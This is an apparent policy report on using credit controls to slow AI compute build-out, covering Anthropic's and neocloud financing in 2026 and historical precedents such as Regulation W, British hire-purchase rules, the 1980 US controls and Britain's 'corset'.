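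Anthropic mostly rents its chips, so a credit control would reach it through its suppliers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, buys its own. Musk says it recently secured $40 billion of debt for Nvidia GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*.

Neoclouds depend on credit the most. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave earned an adjusted operating profit of $128 million and owed $640 million in interest, according to finanzen.net's *Nebius-Aktie stabilisiert sich*. At the end of June it had $5.5 billion in cash and $31.4 billion of debt for which the company itself was liable. Its debt is higher by wider measures. KSL's *Private credit roundup* cites a figure of about $50 billion from the data company LSEG.

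An analyst at the research firm CreditSights expects CoreWeave to burn through about $80 billion over three and a half years, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. At that rate, about $23 billion a year, the cash it held in June would last roughly three months without new funding. Nebius was in a better position, with $8 billion in cash against $8.5 billion of long-term debt. Nebius announced that it raised another $5.75 billion from convertible notes in August, partly to buy GPUs.

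### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic

Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case for whether a lack of financing would limit the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced the plan's debt through later disclosures and found that lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying on growth that hadn't happened yet.

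The chip SPV's $34.5 billion and the data-centre companies' $15.2 billion add up to $49.7 billion of debt, 69% of it for chips. The data-centre loans pay for 1,428 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, at an average of about $10.6 million per megawatt, ranging from $7.7 million at Abernathy to $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc. These are loan amounts, not full costs, and Epoch AI doesn't separate the buildings from their power connections.

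Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, at least when established suppliers are willing to bear part of the risk. That condition is important because Broadcom and Google backed most of the debt. Even with Google's support, the $3.2 billion loan for the Lake Mariner site carries 7.75% interest.

Anthropic is also an unusually favourable test, since its revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months. A weaker developer might not have found the same guarantors. Lenders had committed the money for the chips but had not yet paid it all out, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027.

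It is unclear whether suppliers can keep doing this. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much chip debt as in the first deal, the total would be up to $690 billion. Loans for the data centres, at the average amount per megawatt, would add about $210 billion.

Lenders kept lending for a while after the study's main deals. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a $16 billion package for a Texas site, with Google backing the senior debt. That package is larger than the loans for all five of Epoch AI's sites combined.

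### The tighter credit of autumn 2026

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October their price had fallen enough that a new buyer would earn 15% a year, as Reuters reported in CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. In early November the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds passed 16%. The company still pays the original rate on existing bonds, but the yield indicates what new ones would cost. At 15% instead of 9.675%, each new $1 billion borrowed would cost it another $53 million a year.

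Nebius failed to complete a planned high-yield bond sale in September, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, which doesn't give the sale's size or why it failed. That report is thin evidence on its own, but Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, later said that debt and asset-backed markets had temporarily dried up and that customers' advance payments were filling part of the gap.

In October, Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for data centres and GPUs at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth*. The loan is secured, and its margin can rise to 3.5 points, according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Group Secures $3.5 Bln Credit Facility From Citi* (2026). The rate is less than half the yield on CoreWeave's bonds, but the loan lasts only 364 days, so Nebius must repay or refinance it long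 before new GPUs are likely to earn back their cost.

Data-centre developers also found it harder to borrow. Blackstone-owned QTS cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. This may not have reduced its computing capacity, because the money was meant to replace existing bank debt and Blackstone chose not to pay a higher rate. QTS had already raised $8.5 billion through two project bonds earlier that year.

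In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, more than 30 bankers, investors and others involved in data-centre deals said that raising money had become much harder within months. Some banks had nearly reached their own lending limits. Investors worried about contracts that let customers leave if a site opened late. Oracle had just given notice that it might defer payments if Project Jupiter ran late, and HSBC sold about $300 million of the project's loan at roughly 85 cents on the dollar.

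Stronger borrowers kept raising money. Hyperscalers paid only modestly more interest on new debt, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion between 29 October and early November. Broadcom's $63 billion transaction for Anthropic also came in late October, less than two weeks after the worst of CoreWeave's sell-off.

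Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to every company that wants to supply Anthropic. In August, the British neocloud Nscale signed a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic with a 460-megawatt site in West Virginia. Nscale hasn't secured the money to build or equip the first building, and Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses a deadline, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. Nvidia may guarantee some of the debt for the project.

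That would solve Nscale's problem by adding to the guarantees a few large suppliers have already made. An analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities warned that lenders might become less willing to fund debt backed by the same few guarantors. The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default rose by 49% in a month, though investors still considered that debt far safer than CoreWeave's.

### Scarce credit and scarce hardware

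Hardware was still scarce while credit tightened. Reuters reported in *Alphabet's heavy cloud spending drives bigger-than-expected cash burn*, published by CNA, that shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power persisted in late October. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion or so, because some outside facilities arrived late. Nebius's sales chief, Marc Boroditsky, said the company could sell all its planned 2027 capacity at once, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius Less Exposed To AI Cloud Debt Concerns, Says CRO Marc Boroditsky*. Microsoft's delay is stronger evidence of scarcity, because Boroditsky had an interest in saying that demand was high.

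When hardware is scarce, a credit control may change who gets the chips without changing how many factories make. Suppose factories can make 100 units a year and buyers can pay for 130. If the control removes 20 units of demand, buyers still want 110 and the factories sell all 100. If it removes 50, they sell only 80. With demand D, supply S and lost demand x, sales fall by:

max(0, x − (D − S))

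In the example with 20 units of lost demand, neoclouds lose chips, cash-rich companies get them, and the total build-out doesn't slow.

Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need and only a few companies make, can likewise send it to another customer if one drops out. Power is less flexible because it is tied to a site. A hyperscaler could take over a neocloud's GPU order but have no site with enough power to run the machines. Limits on construction loans could therefore reduce computing capacity even while chips are scarce, although the effect would take longer to appear because lenders have already funded the buildings that will open next.

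Physical delays can also make credit scarcer. If a permit or power connection comes late, the customer may be able to cancel, and lenders would then lose the rent they were counting on. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoria on data centres could affect 45% of planned US capacity. A long credit control could in turn reduce the supply of chips, because chip makers would have less reason to build new factories if they expected fewer orders.

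### If new debt were barred for a year

The following is a rough estimate, not a forecast. It assumes that a government bars new bonds, loans and guarantees for one year but lets borrowers draw on loans they have already signed. It also assumes that companies don't replace the debt with new shares or larger customer prepayments.

| Buyer | Likely effect on purchases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Continue | Its cash flow exceeds its spending |
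| Alphabet and Meta | Continue near the late-2026 pace | Their shortfalls are small, and Meta has large reserves |
| Amazon | Continue or shrink by about a fifth | Its own cash covered 80% of a year's spending |
| Oracle | Most new sites stop | Developers borrow to build them |
| Anthropic | Signed leases continue; new ones through SPVs stop | The SPVs need new debt to buy chips |
| SpaceX | Continue at first, then shrink | It can spend the $40 billion it has already secured |
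| Neoclouds | Shrink by more than half | CoreWeave's June cash would cover about a quarter of a year's expected cash burn |
| Data-centre developers | New projects stop; funded ones continue | They borrow before they collect rent |

A ban that also covered refinancing would be harsher. Nebius would have to find $3.5 billion when Citi's loan came due, and lenders might seize and sell the machines of neoclouds that couldn't repay. Those machines would probably keep running under new owners.

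At the third quarter's pace, the four hyperscalers would spend about $835 billion a year. If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had to stay within their operating cash flow, they would cut about $179 billion of that, but they could avoid much of the cut by drawing on reserves. Everyone else would lose about $227 billion of borrowing, which is the $523 billion total implied by Bank of America's figures minus Goldman Sachs's figure of $296 billion for hyperscaler debt. This is probably too high, because it includes refinancing and the two banks may count debt differently.

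The lost funding would total about $227–406 billion of roughly $1,060 billion in spending, or 20–40%. The lower end is more likely in the first year because hyperscalers have reserves and many projects have signed loans. If buyers could otherwise pay for 130 units and factories could make only 100, losing 20% of demand wouldn't reduce chip sales, but losing 40% would reduce them by 22%.

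## Minimum deposits and maximum repayment periods from 1941 to 1982

The closest precedents for a terms control on GPUs are the rules that the US and British governments once set for buying cars, refrigerators, televisions and similar goods on instalments. The earliest rules had much the same purpose as a general slowdown of AI compute would have. In 1941 the US government wanted factories to make weapons, but households were borrowing to buy goods that required the same metal, machines and workers.

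### Regulation W

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Federal Reserve Board to regulate instalment credit, relying on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The order's purposes included moving resources to defence industries and building up a backlog of demand for consumer goods (reprinted in Haberler, 1942, *Texts of Documents Regarding Government Regulation of Consumer Instalment Credit*). Roosevelt wanted households to postpone their purchases, so the controls could succeed without preventing those purchases permanently.

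The Board's rule, Regulation W, took effect on 1 September 1941. It applied to banks, finance companies and shops that sold listed goods on instalments. Each had to register with its regional Federal Reserve Bank to get a licence, which the Board could suspend after a hearing. A lender that knowingly broke the rule could not enforce the loan. Wilful violations also carried a fine of up to $10,000 and up to ten years in prison.

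The rule was in force for three periods (Elliott, Feldberg and Lehnert, 2013, *The History of Cyclical Macroprudential Policy in the United States*). The wartime order was its legal basis until November 1947. Congress restored it from September 1948 to June 1949, and again from September 1950 to 1952 through the Defense Production Act, which was passed after the Korean War began.

Time reported that before the controls, some buyers paid as little as 4% down and had up to 48 months to pay the rest. The Federal Reserve Board began by requiring a one-third deposit on cars and 10–20% on most other goods, with up to 18 months to pay. It described these terms as in line with normal trade practice, so at first the rule mainly stopped the loosest loans. The terms changed several times after that.

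| Date | Cars | Appliances and other household goods |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | One-third down, 18 months | 10–20% down, 18 months |
| 1942 | One-third down, 15 months | One-third down for most goods, 12 months |
| Spring 1949 | One-third down, 24 months | 10% down, 24 months |
| September 1950 | One-third down, 21 months | 15% down for appliances and 10% for furniture, 18 months |

The 1949 terms are from Time, and the September 1950 terms are from Time's *Government Credit Curb*. The deposit for cars is the same in every row. The Board adjusted the rule by changing the maximum repayment period.

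### The tightening of autumn 1950

The Board announced the September 1950 terms within an hour of President Harry Truman signing the Defense Production Act, but they didn't take effect until 18 September. This gave customers more than a week to buy on the old terms, and some retailers were still offering goods with nothing down and three years to pay.

The Board gave much less warning the second time. At 4 p.m. on Friday 13 October, it announced that the maximum repayment period for cars would fall from 21 months to 15 at the start of Monday. For a car costing $1,800 with a one-third deposit, this raised the monthly payment from about $57 to $80 before interest.

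The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act Regulation W* (1950) records car dealers' complaints to Congress that December. The National Automobile Dealers Association, which had 34,300 members, said that four weeks was too short to judge the first set of terms. Used-car dealers argued that the rule shouldn't apply to them, because their cars were already built and took no steel from the defence programme. Several dealers said that the shorter repayment period discriminated against buyers with low incomes. One in Maine complained that it had also pushed up the price of "so-called junk", presumably because people who could no longer afford the payments on a better car were buying older ones.

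Sales of other goods fell too. Time's *The Silent Cash Register* quoted an Atlanta retailer whose television sales were down by half. That fall is hard to attribute to credit terms, since new taxes came in at about the same time and a dispute over colour broadcasting gave people a reason to delay buying.

### Regulation X and housing

In October 1950 the Board also introduced Regulation X, which limited the size and length of loans for new houses. It covered all kinds of private lenders, and its terms became stricter as the loan got larger. Buyers had to pay the deposit from their own funds, not from a second mortgage or personal loan. Unlike Regulation W, it had a numerical target of cutting home building in 1951 by one-third from the 1950 level.

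Housing starts fell by about one-quarter. The Board's analysts pointed out that builders already had permits for many houses when the rule began, and that work on those houses continued. AI projects with loans already signed could similarly delay the effect of a new control.

Most of the decline came in government-funded housing, where starts fell by 40%, compared with less than 10% for private housing, according to figures cited by Elliott and colleagues. Federal housing agencies had raised their own deposit requirements at the same time, at Truman's request. One likely reason is that buyers with government-backed mortgages usually put down less, so a higher minimum affected more of them. If so, a deposit rule for GPUs would most affect deals like IREN's, in which a loan and a customer's prepayments cover nearly the whole price.

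Bankers, builders and retailers disliked the controls. After hearings in 1952, a congressional subcommittee concluded that the controls had allocated credit inefficiently, and Congress withdrew the Board's authority for both regulations that year.

### British hire-purchase controls

Under hire purchase, a buyer takes the goods at once but owns them only after paying the last instalment. *Monetary Versus Macroprudential Policies* (Aikman, Bush and Taylor, 2016) describes how Britain regulated these contracts from 1952 to 1982. The Board of Trade, a government department, set separate minimum deposits and maximum repayment periods for cars, commercial vehicles, radios and televisions, and furniture.

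Ministers liked the controls because they reached lenders that banking rules did not. Specialist finance companies held about three-quarters of hire-purchase debt and raised most of their money from their own depositors, so limits on bank lending barely affected them. In June 1962, hire-purchase debt was £887 million, about one-seventh of hire-purchase debt and bank lending combined.

In 1959 the Radcliffe Committee, an official inquiry into monetary policy, said that hire-purchase controls were suitable only for short emergencies. Governments kept using them for two more decades. Aikman and colleagues count 28 tightenings and 28 loosenings of British credit controls over 371 months, about one change every six or seven months. Their count also includes ceilings on bank lending and compulsory deposits at the Bank of England, so hire-purchase terms changed less often.

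Frequent changes to the terms made it hard for car and appliance manufacturers to predict sales. In December 1968, a month after the government tightened the terms in an emergency package, hire-purchase sales of vehicles were 38% lower than in November. Retailers had told the Radcliffe Committee years earlier that such sales fell immediately whenever deposits went up and repayment periods got shorter.

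To track the controls over time, Aikman and colleagues use an index of how strict the terms were for each type of good. With a minimum deposit of d per cent and a maximum repayment period of T months, it is:

d + (100 − d)/T

The second part is the monthly repayment as a percentage of the price, before interest. With a 20% deposit and 24 months to pay, the index is 23.3. Raising the deposit to one-third increases it to 36.1, while halving the repayment period increases it only to 26.7. The index therefore mostly reflects changes in deposits, and the British results are weak evidence on the effects of repayment limits. This makes them less useful for AI policy, because an 18-month limit on GPU loans could be at least as restrictive as a 50% deposit.

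### Measured effects

The Federal Reserve reported that consumer instalment credit halved in 1942 and attributed much of the fall to Regulation W. But American factories had stopped making civilian cars early that year, so the deposit rule can't explain the loss of those sales. The Federal Reserve also thought that Roosevelt's public appeals for restraint had persuaded many people to borrow less.

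The post-war years provide a better test. Elliott and colleagues identified each month in which the Board tightened or eased Regulation W, then estimated how credit changed afterwards, allowing for industrial production and earlier credit growth. Twelve months after the Board tightened the rule, total consumer credit was about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. Easing the rule had almost no effect. Interest rates probably don't explain the result, because the Federal Reserve held them down until 1951 to help the Treasury borrow cheaply.

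However, the 6% fall in debt may partly reflect faster repayment rather than fewer purchases, especially as the Board often tightened the rule by shortening the repayment period. Suppose lenders make $100 million of new car loans every month, and borrowers repay them in equal monthly instalments over 21 months. The total owed settles at $1.1 billion. If the maximum repayment period drops to 15 months and new lending stays at $100 million a month, the total owed falls by 11% in the first year, to about $970 million, and eventually to $800 million, even though sales stay the same.

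Total bank credit didn't change after a tightening, which suggests that banks lent the money to other borrowers instead. That would have been a good outcome for a government that wanted to move resources from cars to weapons factories. It would also suit one that wanted to slow AI without reducing credit for the whole economy.

Aikman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of unexpected changes in Britain. They measured how much each announcement surprised investors by how far the share prices of five large banks and the biggest hire-purchase company fell that day. They also allowed for changes in interest rates and taxes. Before 1971, a surprise that lowered bank share prices by 3% was followed by a fall of about 15% in bank lending after a year. Retail sales also fell, while manufacturing output hardly changed.

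The 15% figure is weak evidence about deposit rules because it combines four kinds of control and measures lending by banks, which held only a small part of hire-purchase debt. The main results also hold when hire-purchase rules are left out of the index. The fall in retail sales is more relevant because it measures purchases, although it too reflects all the controls together. Older British studies that looked at hire purchase separately mostly found that tighter terms reduced both credit and spending on durable goods, but only temporarily.

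A credit control can look more effective than it is when customers buy early to avoid it. If a shop normally sells 100 televisions a month and 20 customers hurry to buy before a new rule, it sells 120 one month and 80 the next. Monthly sales fall by a third, but the two-month total is still 200. Elliott and colleagues think something like this happened in 1948, when car sales rose before Regulation W returned and then fell.

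The same problem affects the British figure of 38% for vehicles. If buyers had moved about 24% of a normal month's purchases from December to November, that alone would have produced a 38% fall. The emergency package probably came too suddenly for that many buyers to react in time, but the Bank of England also told banks to reduce their lending that November. The new terms probably caused a real drop in sales, but one month's figures can't show how large it was or how long it lasted.

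### Evasion

Lenders started asking about the limits of Regulation W within days. On 4 September 1941, the Federal Reserve Board's *Interpretation of Law or Regulation* (1941) addressed whether the rule limited the size of an instalment loan not secured by the goods it paid for. A buyer could use such a loan to pay the deposit on a car and so put down no money of their own.

The Federal Reserve Board dealt with this problem partly by requiring borrowers to state, on a form called the *Statement of Borrower*, whether they would use any of the loan to buy listed goods or to pay a deposit on them. The form also covered trade-ins and money borrowed elsewhere. It depended on borrowers telling the truth, since a lender that acted in good faith could still enforce the loan.

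Loans repaid in one sum were another gap. In October 1941 the Federal Reserve Board confirmed that the regulation didn't apply to an ordinary bank loan of this kind, even if the bank expected to renew part of it later, provided it hadn't promised to do so. The Board later extended the regulation to these loans and to shops' charge accounts, as lenders and buyers moved to credit it didn't cover. AI companies already use similar loans. Nebius's 364-day loan from Citi would comply with an 18-month limit on repayment, even though Nebius may well need to refinance it.

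Renting was harder to use as a loophole, because Roosevelt's order treated a lease as credit if the customer could become the owner, or if the payments added up to roughly the value of the goods or more. Under that definition, Anthropic's five-year lease of TPU systems would probably count as credit, since the rent has to repay the $34.5 billion that the SPV borrowed to buy them, but a one-year rental of the same systems probably wouldn't.

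Dealers could also get around a deposit rule by misstating prices. Suppose a car costs $1,800 and the buyer has no cash, only an old car worth $300. The rule requires a one-third deposit, or $600. The dealer writes down a price of $2,250 and an allowance of $750 for the old car, which is one-third of the stated price. The buyer then owes $1,500, the same as in an honest sale with $300 down, so the real deposit is one-sixth of the true price. Roosevelt's order let the Board decide how lenders should work out prices and market values, but no one could realistically have checked the value of every old car.

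It is hard to know how common this was. The evidence submitted to the Joint Committee on Defense Production includes a Nebraska newspaper advertisement from November 1950 for a new Buick with a $50 deposit. The dealer may have been breaking the rule, or may have expected customers to trade in a valuable car.

People seem to have got around British controls less often, because most credit came from banks and finance companies that the authorities could supervise. Some banks cooperated beyond what the law required. In 1960 Midland Bank told its branches to consider the hire-purchase terms when customers wanted a personal loan for the same kinds of goods.

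### Margin rules for buying shares

Congress gave the Federal Reserve similar powers over share purchases in 1934, after many people blamed borrowed money for the crash of 1929. The Federal Reserve changed the margin requirement, which is the minimum deposit for buying shares, 23 times between 1934 and 1974 and has kept it at 50% since.

In 1945, the Federal Reserve raised the margin requirement for buying shares from 40% to 50%, with little visible effect on borrowing. When it raised the requirement to 75% in July, borrowing to buy shares began to fall, but share prices kept climbing because people with cash went on buying. Elliott and colleagues find the same pattern over the longer period. Higher margins generally reduced this kind of borrowing, but there is little evidence that they held down prices or made them less volatile. Under a GPU deposit rule, hyperscalers could similarly keep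 buying with cash.

The original rule, Regulation T, applied to stockbrokers. In 1936, after banks began lending more against shares, the Federal Reserve added Regulation U to cover banks. Regulation U limits loans for buying shares but not loans for other purposes, such as expanding a factory, even if shares are the collateral. Banks that make large loans against shares must therefore get a signed statement of what the money is for.

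A purpose statement works best when the borrower has only one use for the money. An SPV that exists to buy GPUs could hardly claim that its loan was for something else. A hyperscaler could truthfully say that a bond would pay for offices and salaries, then spend the freed-up cash on chips. Share buyers eventually found another way around the margin rules, using options and other derivatives to get the same exposure to share prices with less money down. This is one reason the Federal Reserve stopped adjusting the requirement.

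### How far the comparison with AI compute holds

A GPU rule would be much easier to administer than Regulation W. The Federal Reserve dealt with tens of thousands of lenders and shops and with millions of households, whereas a few hundred large transactions could account for most borrowing for frontier AI compute. Nvidia also sells most of the chips, so a regulator could spot an inflated price by comparing Nvidia's invoices, which would be far easier than checking the value of a used car. Chips from Broadcom and other suppliers would complicate this only slightly.

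The disadvantage is that large companies have more ways to avoid a rule. Critics told Congress in 1952 that people with several sources of credit could avoid Regulation W, while people with few had to do without. The gap in access to credit between hyperscalers and small neoclouds would be even wider. Companies are also less likely than wartime households to hold back because the president asks them to.

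Unlike refrigerators, GPUs earn money. A family has to save for a deposit out of its wages, but a neocloud can raise one by selling shares, so a deposit rule may delay it for less time. A limit on the repayment period may restrict a neocloud more than a family, because shorter loans have higher monthly payments. A family with a good income can manage those payments whatever it buys, but a neocloud has to make them mostly from the rent on its chips, and that rent may not cover an 18-month loan.

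Regulation W offers little guidance on this point because it dealt with goods for personal use. Roosevelt's order let the Board regulate many other loans, but it excluded loans to businesses for business purposes. Britain's rules for commercial vehicles are a closer match, since a haulage company buys a lorry to earn money, but Aikman and colleagues don't estimate the effect on commercial vehicles separately.

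The used-car dealers' complaint of 1950 would come up again with used chips. A government that wanted to slow the build-out could exempt used chips, because reselling a GPU doesn't add to the world's computing power. A government that wanted to keep chips away from a particular company would have to include them, or that company could buy second-hand.

These precedents are better evidence for a temporary slowdown than for a lasting limit. Tighter terms probably made some households wait, as the US government intended in 1941. AI companies that depend on credit would probably have to wait too, but they would have more to gain than households from finding another way to pay, and more money to spend on lawyers and bankers to help them.

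## Ceilings on lending and the growth of other lenders

Regulation W and the British hire-purchase rules set conditions on a purchase, whereas a credit ceiling limits how much a bank lends and lets the bank decide whom to turn away. Supervisors can then check a few hundred balance sheets instead of every sale.

But a customer whom the bank turns away can borrow from a lender outside the ceiling, such as an investment fund or a foreign bank. The bank can also keep the customer's business by arranging the credit in a form that the ceiling doesn't count. This movement of credit to lenders or contracts outside a control is called leakage. If a ceiling makes banks lend $20 billion less and other lenders supply $12 billion of that, total lending falls by only $8 billion.

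### The American controls of 1980

The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorise the Federal Reserve to control "any or all extensions of credit" to fight inflation. According to Schreft's *Credit Controls*, two members of the House attached it to a bill on savings rates that Congress had to pass within days, so it went through without hearings. President Richard Nixon signed the bill for its other provisions and called the credit powers unnecessary.

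President Jimmy Carter used the Act in March 1980, when inflation was very high. Businesses accounted for most of the growth in borrowing, but the common view was that they could easily avoid controls by selling bonds and commercial paper (short-term company debt). Controls on consumer credit looked more practical, and Schreft concludes from White House memos that Carter's advisers favoured them for political reasons. AI companies can also sell bonds and commercial paper, and they can borrow from private-credit funds.

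The programme the Federal Reserve announced on 14 March had six parts. The broadest was a voluntary guideline that banks and finance companies should increase their lending by no more than 6–9% between December 1979 and December 1980. Bank lending had grown at an annual rate of almost 18% in January and February. Lenders with assets of $1 billion or more had to report every month. The Federal Reserve let each bank choose its borrowers, but it discouraged loans for takeovers and speculation and asked banks to keep lending to small businesses, farmers and home buyers.

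Banks had already promised more credit than the guideline allowed. At the end of February, large banks had $248.4 billion of unused loan commitments, compared with $157.3 billion of business loans outstanding in mid-March. If companies had drawn on those commitments, loan growth would have far exceeded 9%. The Federal Reserve suggested that banks work out which promises were legally binding and encourage those customers to wait or borrow elsewhere. A ceiling on AI loans would face the same problem with loans that lenders have signed but not yet paid out.

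The best-known part of the programme was a special deposit on consumer credit. It covered credit cards, overdrafts and unsecured personal loans, but not mortgages or car loans. A lender had to place $15 with the Federal Reserve, at no interest, for every $100 by which its covered credit exceeded its level on 14 March. It therefore had to raise $115 to lend another $100. At an interest rate of 16% a year, roughly what banks then charged each other overnight, the annual funding cost rose from $16 to $18.40. State limits on interest rates stopped many card issuers from passing this increase on to borrowers, which gave them a reason to lend less.

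The special deposit applied to only about $184 billion of the roughly $4 trillion of credit in the economy. Most economists and officials expected it to have little effect.

Banks could also avoid other parts of the programme. Since October 1979 the Federal Reserve had required large banks to hold extra reserves when they raised more money in the wholesale markets, and in March it tightened the rule. A bank could avoid the reserves by moving a customer's loan to a foreign affiliate and sending the affiliate the money to fund it. It could also borrow for terms of more than a year, which the rule didn't cover. A finance chief at a large New York bank said that anyone who didn't want to hold the extra reserves could avoid them.

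Money market funds, which pool savings and lend them for short periods, had to make a special deposit equal to 15% of any growth in their assets. Many closed to new investors so that existing ones wouldn't share the cost. Their managers then opened near-identical funds, known as clones, to take the new money. The clones still owed the deposit, but they could invest at the higher interest rates that followed the announcement, so at first they paid investors more than the old funds did. Money fund assets grew by over 30% between mid-March and late July.

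### The fall in borrowing and the quick withdrawal

Consumer borrowing fell much faster than anyone had planned. Consumer instalment credit shrank at an annual rate of 8% in April and 13% in May, a record. Bank lending had been growing at 15–20% a year, but its growth dropped below 3% in March, and in April it shrank at an annual rate of 5%.

Lenders weren't due to make the first special deposit on consumer credit until 22 May, so it can't have caused this directly. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later said in an interview quoted by Kling that card borrowing was well below its seasonal peak and that the rule could not take effect for some time. People cut up their credit cards anyway and posted the pieces to the president. Card issuers also reacted early. In a congressional survey of 96 charge cards, issuers had added an annual fee to 49% of them and stopped taking applications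 for 42%.

Borrowing would probably have fallen even without the controls, because the economy was already in recession. Economists later dated its start to January 1980, two months before the controls. Schreft argues that the controls made the recession worse. The main evidence is that household spending accounted for 79% of the shortfall in output, compared with an average of 35% in post-war recessions. The timing fits this argument, but the evidence can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the very high interest rates that spring. The forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that the programme reduced sales of new American cars by 500,000, even though car loans were exempt.

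The Federal Reserve halved the special deposits on 22 May and announced the end of the programme on 3 July. Housing starts rose by 70% between May and September. Banks' prime lending rate had also fallen, from 20% in April to 11% in July, so the rebound doesn't prove that the controls had been holding the economy back. That December, Carter signed a law that set the Credit Control Act to expire in June 1982.

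The Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Frederick Schultz, admitted that credit had contracted even in the sectors the programme exempted. A ceiling on loans for frontier AI could similarly make lenders wary of ordinary data centres, at least until they understood the rule. That would be a drawback for a government that wanted to slow only AI. The size of the fall in 1980 is a poor guide to AI lending, though, because a neocloud with a signed customer contract is unlikely to give up its loan for patriotic reasons.

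### Britain's corset

Britain tried to limit bank lending indirectly, by penalising banks whose deposits grew too fast. In 1973 banks increased their lending to the private sector by 33%, and funded it by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale markets. The supplementary special deposits scheme, nicknamed the "corset", set an allowed growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits. A bank that grew faster had to deposit part of the excess at the Bank of England, where it earned no interest.

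The government applied the scheme three times: from December 1973 until February 1975, for nine months from November 1976, and for two years from June 1978. The penalty rose with the size of the excess. If a bank pays interest rate r on a deposit and must hand over a share s of it, the money it can still lend costs r/(1 − s). The table uses the penalty rates that applied from November 1974 and assumes the bank pays 15% on deposits.

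| Excess over allowed growth | Share placed with the Bank of England | Cost of the money left to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 3–5% | 25% | 20% |
| Over 5% | 50% | 30% |

Few banks could lend profitably at 30%, and for most of the scheme's life few paid any penalty. Some had slowed their lending, and demand for loans fell anyway in 1974. Others had moved business to where the scheme did not count it.

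Bank bills were the largest measured way around the limit. Suppose a company wants to borrow £10 million. Its bank could take a £10 million deposit and lend it on, which would count toward the limit. Or the company could sell an investor a written promise, guaranteed by the bank, to pay £10 million in three months. The company gets its money, the investor holds something about as safe as a bank deposit, and the bank earns a fee. Neither a loan nor a deposit appears on the bank's balance sheet.

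*The supplementary special deposits scheme*, a 1982 Bank of England review, gives estimates of the bills held outside the banking system, known as the "bill leak".

| Period of the scheme | Bills outside banks around the start | Highest or final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | £350 million | £500 million |
| 1976–77 | £320 million | £430 million |
| 1978–80 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million |

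The leak stayed small while the limit was easy to meet, then grew about eighteenfold in the last period, when demand for credit was strong and penalties began to take effect. After the scheme ended, the leak fell below £500 million. In the first month, bills held outside the banks fell by £1 billion and private deposits rose by £3 billion. This is good evidence that banks had used the bills mainly to avoid the corset. The official measure of the money supply was probably between £50 billion and £60 billion at the time, so the bills peaked at around 5% of it.

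This understates the total leakage, because banks and their customers had other ways around the limit. Banks took more deposits before an expected corset to start from a higher base, and the government responded by backdating the base period. They also sold assets to the discount houses, specialist firms outside the scheme. Small banks were exempt and grew unusually fast. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, companies could also borrow and deposit sterling abroad. The Bank of England's governor asked British banks not to use offshore offices to escape the limit, but he had no such influence over foreign banks.

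Counting the bills toward the ceiling would have been easy, since analysts already tracked them, but the Bank of England doubted that it would have helped. Large companies might have issued bills without a bank's guarantee and lent the proceeds to their suppliers and customers, and this lending would have been harder to track. In AI finance, Broadcom's support for the notes of Anthropic's SPV works much like a bank's guarantee on a bill, and a ceiling that counted only loans would miss it.

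The review acknowledges that a short-lived control can have a real effect, because new markets take time and money to set up. This argument is weaker for AI lending in 2026, because private-credit funds, leasing vehicles and bond investors already finance GPUs under standard contracts and could take over a bank's business within months. Announcing an end date may also weaken a control. When the government said in March 1980 that the corset would end in June, more banks moved into the higher penalty bands, and the review suggests that some accepted the penalties for a few months to protect their market share.

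### French credit ceilings

Limits on lending seem to have worked better in France, where the state had far more control over banks. *Macroprudential policy and quantitative instruments* (Kelber and Monnet, 2014) describes how other European central banks also relied more on quantitative controls than on interest rates between 1945 and the 1970s.

The French government nationalised the central bank, the Banque de France, in December 1945 and put it in charge of supervising other banks. Banks had to report their loans to a National Credit Council, which used the information to guide lending by sector and region. Until 1957, banks also needed permission for each large loan. A regulator that wanted to cap AI loans would need a similar register of loans, since it isn't always clear what loans to SPVs and cloud companies pay for.

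In February 1958 the Banque de France introduced a ceiling on each bank's total lending, set at the level of late 1957, or up to 3% higher if the bank could justify it. In 1963 it allowed lending to grow by 12%, compared with 17.4% the year before, and then cut the limit to 10%. A bank that lent too much could lose some of its access to cheap central bank loans. From 1970 such a bank had to deposit part of the excess with the central bank instead.

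The Banque de France expected banks to look for ways around each limit. From 1948 it restricted how much banks could borrow from it, but they could still fund new loans by selling their large holdings of government debt, so it required them to keep a minimum amount of that debt. By 1960 banks could get around the limits by selling medium-term loans to the central bank, so it required them to hold a minimum share of liquid assets that included those loans. Monnet counts more than 15 tools used between 1948 and 1973, none of them for the whole period.

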